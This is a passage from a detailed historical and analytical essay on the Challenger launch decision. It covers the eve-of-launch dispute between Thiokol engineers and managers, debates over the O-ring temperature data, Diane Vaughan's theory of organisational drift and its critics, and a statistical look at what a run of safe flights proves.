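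The main call began at about 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. They had only telephones and the charts that Thiokol had faxed, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the primary ring would take longer to move into the gap, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal either. When someone asked him to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight.

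Mulloy disagreed. He said NASA had accepted since 1982 that it was flying with one dependable seal, and that nothing in Thiokol's data changed the reasons for accepting it. George Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled." He later confirmed this to the Commission, but softened the word to "somewhat appalled" and said he had meant Thiokol's reading of some of the data. He also said on the call that he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objections, and Boisjoly testified that he did say this.

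The evidence for another well-known remark is weaker. In a later interview with Retro Report, a producer of news documentaries, McDonald quoted Mulloy as asking, "Thiokol, when the hell do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but he could not remember when, and he had met nobody outside the room at Kennedy who had heard them. If nobody outside that room heard the remark, it cannot have swayed the managers in Utah. Mulloy explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that NASA might have had to wait until April under such a rule.

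Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, said he would not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. He then asked for five minutes off the line, which became about half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund did not dispute this when Rogers questioned him. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without polling the engineers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching, though he acknowledged that some had since said they would support the decision.

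At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. The managers had two main arguments. The first was that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal. But the tests supported a factor of only about two and a half, the figure Mulloy later gave the Commission, and the argument again assumed that the ring had moved into place in time. The second was that if the primary ring failed to seal, the secondary ring was in position and would seal instead. Because of joint rotation, the secondary ring could do this only if it sealed very early, and Boisjoly had just explained why cold might prevent that.

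Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers at Kennedy during the caucus and after the call. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range.

Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which a storm was driving back towards shore, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the dispute was a Level III matter that his project had resolved, and that it broke no launch rule and required no waiver. At about 5 a.m., he told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the dispute, but Lucas was not in the launch decision chain. Aldrich, the Associate Administrator, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

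The launch director, Gene Thomas, said that he would not have launched had he known about the engineers' warning. But people who had just seen a crew die may have overestimated how strongly they would have reacted to it beforehand. Lucas knew that morning that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting for 53°F. He did not pass this on because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster that treated the matter as settled.

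### A limit at odds with the record

Thiokol had chosen 53°F because it was the temperature of flight 51-C, which had the worst blow-by yet seen in a field joint. No test had shown that a joint was safe at 53°F and unsafe just below it. Lund said the engineers did not know how much further they could go. This was a good reason for caution, but by setting the limit there, Thiokol made the temperature of the most alarming flight on record the boundary of what was safe.

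The engineers' earlier decisions also made the limit hard to defend. After 51-C, Thiokol had told NASA that the next flight might behave the same way and that this was acceptable. It had also cleared further flights after 61-A, which had soot behind primary rings at 75°F. Boisjoly reused his main chart, unchanged, from the August 1985 briefing, which had concluded that the Shuttle was safe to fly. McDonald had written to Marshall on 10 December asking it to close the O-ring problems. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of data, notes in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997) that the eve-of-launch recommendation was Thiokol's only one against a launch in 12 years.

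Some test data also suggested that the O-rings could seal in the cold. One of Thiokol's charts listed four motors that had fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F, and their seals had held. Mulloy could cite two laboratory tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, although he confirmed to Ride that these used a test rig and not a real joint.

McDonald thought that Thiokol could have cited a better limit than 53°F. He understood the motor to be qualified for 40 to 90°F, and he told the Commission that he could see why NASA had challenged 53°F but never why it would accept less than 40°F. Mulloy said that night that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine," since that much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. He doubted that every part of the motor met the 40°F requirement, but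 the requirement was a reference standard that did not depend on how much damage earlier flights had survived, and the forecast was well below 40°F.

Mulloy told Retro Report that "we'd been rationalizing this erosion since the second flight." The people who objected on 27 January had taken part in that rationalizing, and their colleagues could answer the warning by repeating earlier reassurances.

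### What the temperature data showed

The comparison with 61-A weakened Boisjoly's case most. One engineer said that there had been blow-by on both the hottest motor and the coldest. Boisjoly replied that the two flights were very different, since the soot on 61-A was lighter than the blackened grease on 51-C and covered a much smaller arc. But with only two flights to compare, he could not show that temperature explained the difference.

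The Commission later plotted joint temperatures for the seven flights with damage to a field joint. They ranged from 53 to 75°F, and no trend was visible. A second plot covered all 24 flights by adding the 17 with no recorded field-joint damage, all of which had flown at 66°F or above. Damage had therefore occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The managers had looked only at the damaged flights, which cannot show how often warm flights returned without damage.

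These counts cover only field joints, so 51-B and 61-B are listed as undamaged even though 51-B had the deepest erosion of any flight, in a nozzle joint, and 61-B had erosion in both nozzle joints. Leaving out nozzle joints is reasonable because their secondary seal was more reliable and the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. But anyone who thought of O-ring damage as a single problem, as the readiness reviews often had, would have remembered many cases in warm weather. The cold group also contains only four flights, none within 20 degrees of the temperature forecast for the launch.

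Tufte blames Thiokol's charts. He considers the "clear proximate cause" of the accident to be the failure to assess the link between cold and damage on earlier flights. The 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights, and none of them set damage against temperature. Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown, giving each flight a damage score that combined erosion, heating and blow-by. Flight 51-C scores 11 and flight 61-A scores 4, and the scores rise steeply as the temperature falls. With such a graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

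Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) published a reply in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he also knew what the engineers had in front of them. The reply makes three objections:

- The engineers did not have the temperatures of all the earlier launches, although they had tried to get them.
- The graph measures the wrong thing. The engineers' main fear was that a cold ring would never seal, and a combined damage score lumps blow-by together with milder erosion.
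- The graph mixes the temperature of the rings with that of the air. On 51-C the air was at 64°F when the rings were at 53°F.

The first objection is the most serious, because it means Tufte faults the engineers for leaving out figures they did not have. It also qualifies the Commission's finding that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the correlation. NASA and Thiokol as organisations could have done that analysis at any time in the previous year, but a handful of engineers in Utah probably could not have done it in an afternoon. The third objection matters less, because even with an error of 11 degrees, Challenger would still have been far colder than any earlier flight.

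A better graph also probably would not have stopped the launch. It would have answered the point about 61-A, and that might have been enough for Lund. But Hardy and Mason relied on more than the lack of a correlation. Both allowed that cold might slow the primary ring and let gas past it, but they argued that the joint would survive because the secondary ring would seal or because the primary could lose a good deal of rubber. To someone who held that view, Tufte's graph would have shown that cold brought more of a kind of damage NASA had already accepted.

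### Who had to prove what

At a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was safe. Boisjoly testified that on 27 January the engineers instead had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe, a description he credited to a colleague. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realised only some days later that the roles had switched.

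The engineers could not have met that demand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since only one of Challenger's six field joints failed. Boisjoly agreed. He had argued that cold might slow the seal enough to put the joint in a condition it had never been in, and past flights could neither confirm nor rule that out.

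Others on the call did not think anything had been reversed. Hardy described the discussion as typical of many readiness reviews and said nobody had been prevented from speaking. Robison and colleagues quote Russell, a Thiokol engineer, as saying it was "very much like a Flight Readiness Review." Mason said Hardy's and Mulloy's comments made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. The Commission nonetheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

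The two accounts can be reconciled. Marshall's managers may well have questioned Thiokol's data as sharply as they always did. Hard questions about weak data count against flying at an ordinary review, but when the contractor is recommending a delay, they count in favour of flying unless somebody insists that doubt is itself a reason to wait, and nobody in authority did. Mulloy treated the existing launch rules as the default because 24 flights had used them, so the 53°F limit had to be justified.

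Something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and at 9 a.m. Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because it did not know where the ice would go. John Peller, its vice president of engineering, recalled telling NASA that damage was unlikely but that "we cannot prove it is safe." NASA normally asked the company for that proof. Aldrich took Rockwell's warning as a small added risk and decided to go ahead. The Commission found that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous and that ice did not cause the accident, but also that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. Aldrich, too, treated launching as the default, and the O-ring dispute the night before cannot explain why, because Rockwell had no part in it and he had not heard of it.

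## How does Vaughan explain the drift, and what do her critics say?

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake made by people who were following the rules. She recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she took up the case in 1986 because it looked like misconduct. She had already published a theory that organisations break rules because competition and scarcity put them under pressure, their structure gives them opportunities, and regulators fail to stop them. NASA seemed to fit, because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had described schedule pressure, broken rules and information kept from senior officials. Vaughan eventually rejected the explanation that managers knew the launch was dangerous and broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

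### Did managers knowingly break the rules?

Vaughan worked mainly from documents. The National Archives held over 122,000 pages of NASA records from the investigation, along with about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified before the Commission. She went through the launch decisions in chronological order and compared what participants said afterwards with what they had written or presented at the time. She waited until 1992 to interview five key NASA managers, because by then she knew the records well enough to ask questions that the Commission had not.

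Vaughan's definition of misconduct required a broken rule. She checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and concluded that all three actions had complied. She thought the Commission had misunderstood NASA's language. When its members heard that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint before each flight, they thought he had ignored it, but waiving it meant signing a formal exception after an extra review.

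Feynman had reacted similarly to the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other Shuttle parts. She traced them to a 1981 NASA document that required engineers to decide whether the risks remaining after every precaution were acceptable. Her finding answers only part of Feynman's complaint. He also objected that NASA kept flying because it had got away with the risk the last time, and Vaughan agrees that successful missions helped convince the engineers that flying was safe.

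Vaughan's broader conclusion that NASA broke no rules goes too far. Like Mulloy, she describes a launch constraint as a way to get an extra review rather than to stop a flight. But Marshall's 1980 letter set a stricter test. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Mulloy admitted that he had not told Level II directly about the constraint, although he pointed out that the joint problems came up in the readiness reviews.

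Another limitation of the documents is that they record the reasons people gave, and a manager who was knowingly gambling might have produced much the same charts. Testimony from after the accident may not settle the matter either. McDonald, the Thiokol manager who argued against the launch at Kennedy, later wrote a memoir, *Truth, Lies and O-Rings*. The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance notes in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that he describes untruthful behaviour by some NASA and Thiokol staff in the days and months after the accident.

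However, lying about a decision afterwards does not prove that someone thought it dangerous beforehand, and some evidence suggests the managers were sincere. Several still believed the second seal would work after NASA had officially stopped counting on it, and briefings from before the accident also relied on it. If the managers had been hiding a known danger, they would have been more worried in private than on paper, but they seem to have been less worried.

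Schedule pressure was real, but it did not override every objection, and NASA often delayed launches. Vaughan notes that it had put off Challenger's last flight three times and the Columbia flight before it seven times. She also notes that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay.

### The repeating cycle

Once she had dropped the misconduct explanation, Vaughan reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 onwards and found a sequence of five steps. The decisions that followed flight 41-B in 1984 show how it works:

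1. A signal of potential danger appears. 41-B came back with eroded O-rings.
2. An official act acknowledges the danger. Thiokol filed a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They concluded that a ring could survive the worst erosion they thought possible, 0.090 inches.
4. An official act accepts the risk. The Level I review approved the next flight, 41-C, on the understanding that some erosion was possible.
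5. The Shuttle launches. 41-C returned safely, and the 0.090-inch limit became a precedent.

The safe return turned the limit from an engineering estimate that somebody had to defend into the standard by which engineers judged the next case of damage. They no longer compared damage with the original expectation that there would be none.

Vaughan writes that this sequence repeated "launch after launch," but it fits the O-ring record best from early 1984 to the middle of 1985. No board discussed the damage on STS-2 before the next flight, so none accepted it. By the autumn of 1985, Mulloy no longer counted erosion as an anomaly, and there was little left to review. Formal acceptance therefore explains only part of the drift, which also depended on the early failure to review the damage.

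### Three causes

Vaughan gives three causes for the pattern and argues that no single one would have been enough. Two of them have confusingly similar names.

Vaughan uses "production of culture" to mean the way people who work on a problem together come to share beliefs about it. At Marshall and Thiokol, the shared belief was that O-ring erosion was an acceptable risk. Engineers and managers arrived at the 0.090-inch limit together, for example, and then relied on it. Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the analyses that justified earlier launches, though she had expected to find that managers had bullied them into agreement. She adds in *System Effects* that a group becomes more committed to a decision once others in the organisation know about it and it seems to have worked. Newcomers may object at first, but they tend to go along when they learn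 the reasoning.

The "culture of production" is the wider set of pressures that made such compromises seem normal. Vaughan traces it to the start of the Shuttle program, when the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of success. Engineers also learn in their training and at work to expect limited money and firm deadlines. A booster manager told her in 1992 that he had spent far more time each day on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." The project's chief engineer told her that a redesign needed a strong reason because it took money and time, and that someone would have had to show that the Shuttle was unsafe to fly. By his account, anyone who wanted to change the joint already faced the same burden of proof as Thiokol's engineers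 did on 27 January.

The third cause, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. Division of labour and hierarchy kept the seriousness of the problem from people who could have acted, without anyone having to hide it. According to Vaughan, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. After the cold launch of 51-C, for example, Thiokol's remark that low temperature made blow-by more likely reached a Marshall board but not the Level I review. NASA's safety staff could not make up for this. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that they relied for money and authority on the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers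 had classed it as serious.

These causes also affected how each new piece of evidence looked when it arrived. Vaughan argues that people who know about the accident see a series of clear warnings, while the engineers saw signals of three less alarming kinds:

- **Mixed signals.** Damage on one flight was followed by flights without any. The erosion on STS-2 came before two years in which engineers found no more, which suggested that better handling of the putty had worked.
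- **Weak signals.** The damage seemed to come from circumstances that were unlikely to return, such as the exceptional cold before 51-C.
- **Routine signals.** Damage became so frequent that people expected it. By late 1985, nozzle erosion took up a line or less in the reviews.

Vaughan had found the same pattern in an earlier study of how couples separate, in which the partner being left often missed the signs until it was too late.

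### Communication, groupthink and fine-tuning

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process and poor communication. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage, and that the question was how they judged the risk. She is right that everyone knew about the erosion, but the launch constraint and the concern about cold were not known to everyone. Marshall also apparently gave instructions to drop the sentence about low temperature from the August 1985 conclusions, which looks more like one person's choice than an effect of hierarchy.

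Vaughan argues that the Commission made some of the same mistakes as NASA. It had three months to report, so its members relied on investigators to summarise the evidence and recommend witnesses, and they searched the documents by keyword. Fifteen working engineers were on the eve-of-launch call, but the Commission heard from only the seven who had opposed the launch. She thinks this made the dispute look like one between good engineers and bad managers.

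Vaughan is right that the Commission misread a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, but the Commission was right that Ray had serious doubts about the joint design. It reported that he had called the design unacceptable. Vaughan points out that he had applied the word to the option of making no change, and that he later joined a team that carried out the changes he had listed. However, no booster before the accident had the new tang he recommended, and his later memos with Miller condemned the design itself.

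*The Challenger Accident* shares Vaughan's view that the Commission "oversimplified complex events" and judged them in hindsight. It goes further in defending the managers, arguing that they could not have prevented the accident because they did not think the joints were hazardous. This does not follow, because a manager can fix a part that falls short of its design without predicting a disaster. Marshall's engineers had debated adding the capture feature to the steel boosters years earlier. Vaughan, by contrast, calls the accident preventable because the warning signs built up over so many years.

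Before Vaughan's book, many social scientists explained the launch as groupthink, according to the magazine Astronomy. In groupthink, members of a group put harmony first, censor their own doubts and rationalise the group's choice. This may explain why nobody spoke up when Reinartz asked for objections at the end of the call, but it doesn't fit well with the open disagreement between Thiokol and NASA during much of the evening. It also does little to explain why different people kept making the same decision over several years.

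The organisation theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken came closer to Vaughan's view in their 1988 paper *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*. They argued that repeated success makes people more confident that the next attempt will succeed. Engineers add safety margins, managers look for savings, and each success makes the margins look more like waste. The organisation keeps trimming them until a serious failure shows that it has trimmed too far.

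Starbuck and Milliken's theory describes NASA's management of the program better than its treatment of the O-rings. NASA declared the Shuttle operational after four flights and reduced its safety staff even as the flight rate rose. Hardy, who had managed the booster project, later said that the motors had gone through too few tests, and too mild ones, compared with the Saturn rockets. But the gas damage to the O-rings was a surprise that engineers had to interpret, not the result of a plan to save money. Starbuck and Milliken also argue that engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, whereas Vaughan found that the two groups usually agreed. Her theory therefore better explains how NASA accepted the damage, while theirs better explains why it had so little time and money to investigate.

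### Culture or power?

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that managers had used their power to override the engineers, and that a cultural explanation obscured this. Perrow is best known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, but he did not consider Challenger one of those accidents.

His account fits well with the evening of 27 January, when four Thiokol managers overruled their engineers. The managers also had a commercial reason to please NASA. *The Challenger Accident* notes that Thiokol's contract was coming up for renewal and that NASA was seeking proposals from other companies to become a second supplier.

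The earlier years are harder to classify. Vaughan points to agreement between engineers and managers, but some engineers may have agreed only because they had given up. Ben Powers, a Marshall propulsion engineer, recalled in *The Challenger Accident* that he and his colleagues accepted the joint "after we had been turned down over and over." Miller said someone in his position did not push a point and try to back managers into a corner. Another engineer, Jerry Peoples, remembered managers listening politely and sometimes looking bored. But Ray told investigators he felt free to call anybody.

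An engineer told government investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "really I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Vaughan quotes this as a sign that engineers had absorbed a belief in hierarchy, but it could just as easily support Perrow if read as a statement about who had the power to decide. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know whether the engineers thought the joint was safe when they went along with it. Vaughan reports that both Ray and Boisjoly considered the boosters an acceptable risk before the eve-of-launch call. Yet Boisjoly's memo to Lund in July 1985, and Ebeling's view that autumn that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, suggest that at least some of the engineers no longer believed the risk was acceptable.

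Vaughan plays down Boisjoly's memo because "catastrophe" was an official NASA category that applied to over 700 Shuttle parts. The word may have been routine, but the memo's "jump ball" remark and its request for a dedicated team were not. Boisjoly also wrote the memo for a vice president of his own company, so how NASA's managers would have read it matters less than Vaughan suggests.

Brown, a historian of technology, makes a related argument in his chapter *NASA Cultures*. He compares the official reports on three fatal NASA accidents and concludes that management and engineering had grown apart. But a NASA manager told Vaughan that managers and engineers thought alike because "we are all engineers by training." Brown's comparison cannot settle the disagreement, because one of his sources is the Commission's report, which Vaughan says exaggerates the divide.

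Vaughan's later work gives more weight to power. In *System Effects*, she criticises the Commission for failing to mention managers' power over engineers, which she says stifled the engineers' input in crucial decisions. This brings her closer to Perrow, though she still treats that power as a product of NASA's structure, while he stresses the people who used it.

### Does the theory excuse the people involved?

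Vaughan sent a draft to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. Most of their corrections were minor, and she reports that only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He felt she had explained away his ability to act, although he had used it more than almost anyone else on the call.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan holds that structure strongly influences organisations, but that individual choice and chance also matter. Her main argument, about prevention, is that if the causes lie in budgets, structure and shared beliefs, new people in the same jobs will face the same pressures. She mentions that after a talk at NASA headquarters, two administrators compared an engineer from each Shuttle accident who had raised concerns and then backed down, and asked her why replacing such people was not the solution. NASA had moved or retired the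 managers it held responsible for Challenger, but it still lost Columbia. This suggests that changing personnel was not enough, but it does not show that the original managers were blameless.

The choice between mistake and misconduct leaves out negligence. People can sincerely believe something is safe and still be at fault for not checking. Mulloy broke no rule by failing to ask why the launch constraint left out the more dangerous field joint, but it was his job to ask. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan writes that individual negligence does not explain why NASA kept flying. She may be right about the pattern over many years, but individuals could still have been negligent in particular decisions.

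Not everyone with experience at NASA thought it was normal to fly with known damage. Chris Kraft, a former director of Johnson Space Center, said in 1991 that continuing to fly after both rings in a joint had burned was "a cardinal sin," according to *The Challenger Accident*. He spoke with hindsight, but he was judging NASA by a rule he regarded as basic to human spaceflight.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan also argues that the threat of punishment does little to prevent such accidents where people have come to see deviance as normal and acceptable. Someone who believes a decision is proper has no reason to weigh the penalty for it.

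Thiokol's contract suggests that this is too pessimistic about penalties aimed at companies. *The Challenger Accident* reports that the contract paid little for safety and had no penalty for anomalies in flight. At the time of the accident, NASA was considering paying Thiokol an incentive fee of $75 million, close to the maximum. A financial penalty for every burned ring would have given the company a reason to fix the joint sooner, even if its managers thought the damage was harmless.

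### Could evidence prove the theory wrong?

Vaughan's first hypothesis could be refuted, since she gave it up when the records contradicted it. Some findings would also count against its replacement, such as private notes in which managers admitted that the joint was unsafe, or proof that most engineers had opposed flying since 1984, but she reports neither.

Other parts of the theory are harder to test. Vaughan calls signals mixed when some flights return without damage, weak when the kind of damage is unusual, and routine when damage is frequent. Almost any series of flights fits one of these descriptions, so an analyst who already knows about the disaster can find a reason why people missed the warnings. Vaughan even treats the heated argument of 27 January as conformity, because the participants followed the accepted ways of settling a dispute.

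The concept of culture is another difficulty. La Porte, a political scientist who also contributed to *NASA Cultures*, finds it useful but calls it a "slippery concept." Silbey (2009) notes in a review that a broken "safety culture" has become a common explanation for technological failures, but that sociologists who study disasters, including Vaughan and Perrow, tend to be more sceptical of the term. Vaughan is more precise than most because she ties NASA's culture to budgets, training and particular decisions.

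Vaughan's comparison of Challenger with her earlier work raises a further problem. She found that the case fit her theory of misconduct remarkably well, with the culture of production taking the place of competition and scarcity, and structural secrecy taking the place of regulatory failure. Yet she had concluded that Challenger was not a case of misconduct. If the same conditions can lead to either deliberate rule-breaking or an honest mistake, an investigator cannot use them to determine which occurred and needs evidence about what people knew.

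Vaughan answers doubts about her theory by saying that it made a successful prediction. She ended the 1996 book by warning that NASA was again short of money and under pressure to produce. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) says that this warning amounted to predicting another accident, and that the loss of Columbia in 2003 showed that her explanation applied beyond Challenger. In a new preface to the enlarged edition of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) traces Columbia to a similar decision-making process. The prediction deserves some credit because it covered the causes as well as the event. But it gave no date, and another accident was always possible with an experimental vehicle. Vaughan also helped write the official report on Columbia, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

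Finally, Vaughan developed the theory from cases that had ended badly. Before Challenger, she had been comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. A researcher who studies only failures cannot tell whether the same process is just as common in organisations that never have a disaster. Her own findings suggest that it is, since engineers accepted anomalies on many Shuttle parts that never caused an accident, and she writes that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change." If the process is that common, it cannot by itself explain why one part failed.

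Vaughan notes that NASA stopped flights to repair problems that plainly threatened the Shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but kept flying with ambiguous damage that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. This contrast suggests a narrower and more testable theory, that drift is most likely where damage is hard to interpret and does no immediate harm. She also acknowledges that researchers know less about organisations that start to drift and then recover.

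Vaughan has since studied air traffic control, a system that usually works, in her 2021 book *Dead Reckoning*. The author's note to Vaughan (2024) describes the book as her "negative case." This partly answers the criticism, but air traffic control differs from the Shuttle program in more than its culture. Controllers can often see within minutes whether a decision has worked, while booster engineers had to wait for the hardware to be recovered from the sea.

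## How much does a run of safe flights prove?

NASA had launched the Shuttle 24 times before Challenger's last flight and brought every crew home, and that record reassured both managers and engineers. Those 24 successes are evidence of safety, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem, and only for flights like those already flown.

### What 24 successes rule out

Suppose every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and no flight affects any other. The chance of surviving one flight is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. A dangerous vehicle can build up a clean record by luck, but this becomes less likely as the record grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give the record less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The highest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

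p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 24 flights, this upper bound is 11.7 percent. A vehicle that failed on one flight in nine would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n for long records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without complications. For 24 flights it gives 12.5 percent, which is slightly too high. Confidence grows slowly, and NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

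The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, so it is a poor estimate of the risk on the next flight. A Bayesian calculation can estimate that risk, but the analyst must first choose a prior, which states a belief about p before seeing the flights. A convenient prior, the beta distribution, works like a record of a + b imaginary earlier flights, a of which ended in a loss. After n safe flights, the estimated chance of a loss on the next one is a/(a + b + n). Setting a = b = 1 treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With that prior, the estimate after 24 safe flights is 1/26, or 3.8 percent.

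That neutral-looking prior gives even odds that the Shuttle would fail on more than half its flights, which nobody believed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice of prior matters more than usual when there are no failures in the data. In one example, doctors give a new contrast agent to 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the rate of such reactions. If the analyst also uses what doctors know about the older agent, the 95 percent limit falls to 0.11 percent. They recommend using such knowledge openly.

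For the Shuttle, the obvious outside knowledge was the record of other solid rockets. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's Appendix F to the Presidential Commission's report, cites a study by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable rate for mature rockets. The Shuttle had two boosters, so its rate would be about 1 in 25. The table compares the results of several starting beliefs after 24 safe flights.

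| Starting belief | Chance of loss on the next flight | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None; the classical bound | No estimate | 11.7% |
| Every failure rate equally likely | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Extreme rates, near 0 or 100 percent, more likely (the "Jeffreys" prior) | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| One loss in 25 flights, from other rockets | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| One loss in 100,000 flights | 0.001% | 0.003% |

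The last row uses the failure rate that NASA's managers claimed. Someone who starts with that much confidence learns almost nothing from 24 flights, because the imaginary record is thousands of times longer than the real one.

### When the next flight is different

All these calculations treat the flights as repetitions of the same experiment, but NASA changed the putty, raised the leak-check pressure and introduced lighter booster cases, and the weather varied. Only four of the 24 flights had joints at 63°F or below, and all four returned safely. Those four flights alone give an upper bound of 53 percent. No flight had joints below 53°F, so the record sets no upper bound on the risk of a launch at about 31°F.

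The overall figure can be misleading. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 percent in mild weather and 50 percent in freezing weather. A Shuttle that flies 24 times in mild weather has a 79 percent chance of a perfect record, and its owners may reasonably conclude that the risk is low. If they then launch in freezing weather, they have a 50 percent chance of losing it. Their record was accurate for mild weather, but they were wrong to apply it to freezing weather.

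Counting joints instead of flights does not lower the upper bound on the risk per flight. Each Shuttle had six field joints, so 24 flights amount to 144 joint firings without a disaster, which gives an upper bound of 2.1 percent per joint. But all six joints have to hold on every flight, and combining their risks gives the same 11.7 percent bound as before. The joints on one Shuttle were also not independent trials, since they all got cold on the same night.

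A run of safe flights can also lead managers to accept a little more damage or check a little less, which makes later flights riskier than the ones in the run. The formula can't account for this because it holds p constant.

### What damage without disaster shows

Counting only disasters also treats a flight with burned rings the same as one with clean rings. Of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, seven (30 percent) had some damage in a field joint. If analysts count any departure from the design as a failure, those seven flights were failures.

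An eroded ring that still seals is evidence that the joint can survive that much damage in those conditions, so there is some margin. But the designers expected no gas to reach the ring, so the erosion is also evidence that they misunderstood how the joint works. An engineer should therefore become more confident that a ring can survive that depth of erosion, but less confident in other predictions that depend on the same understanding of the joint.

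A chart in NASA's records of the investigation uses only the reassuring half. Its compilers counted erosion of the primary ring in six of 171 field joints and soot behind the ring in two, but concluded that the primary ring had "sealed effectively even with erosion" in all the field joints examined. They also noted that the one eroded secondary ring, in a nozzle joint, had lost only a quarter of the "estimated safe depth." They measured the damage against what a ring could survive rather than against the design.

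Other figures suggest that erosion was a warning of something worse. In a worked example prepared after the accident, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* compares field joints with and without erosion. Gas had blown past the primary ring in 29 percent of the eroded joints, against 1.5 percent of the others. The first percentage comes from only seven joints, and escaping gas erodes rubber, so the blow-by may have caused the erosion rather than the other way round. Either way, an eroded ring was more likely to have sealed late, which was the failure Boisjoly feared.

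### Feynman's objection

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

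The record of 24 safe flights could hardly settle this disagreement. The chance of such a record was 79 percent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and almost 100 percent if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of less than 1.3. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence for the engineers' estimate. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22 percent at the engineers' rate but only about 1 in 4,000 at the managers' rate.

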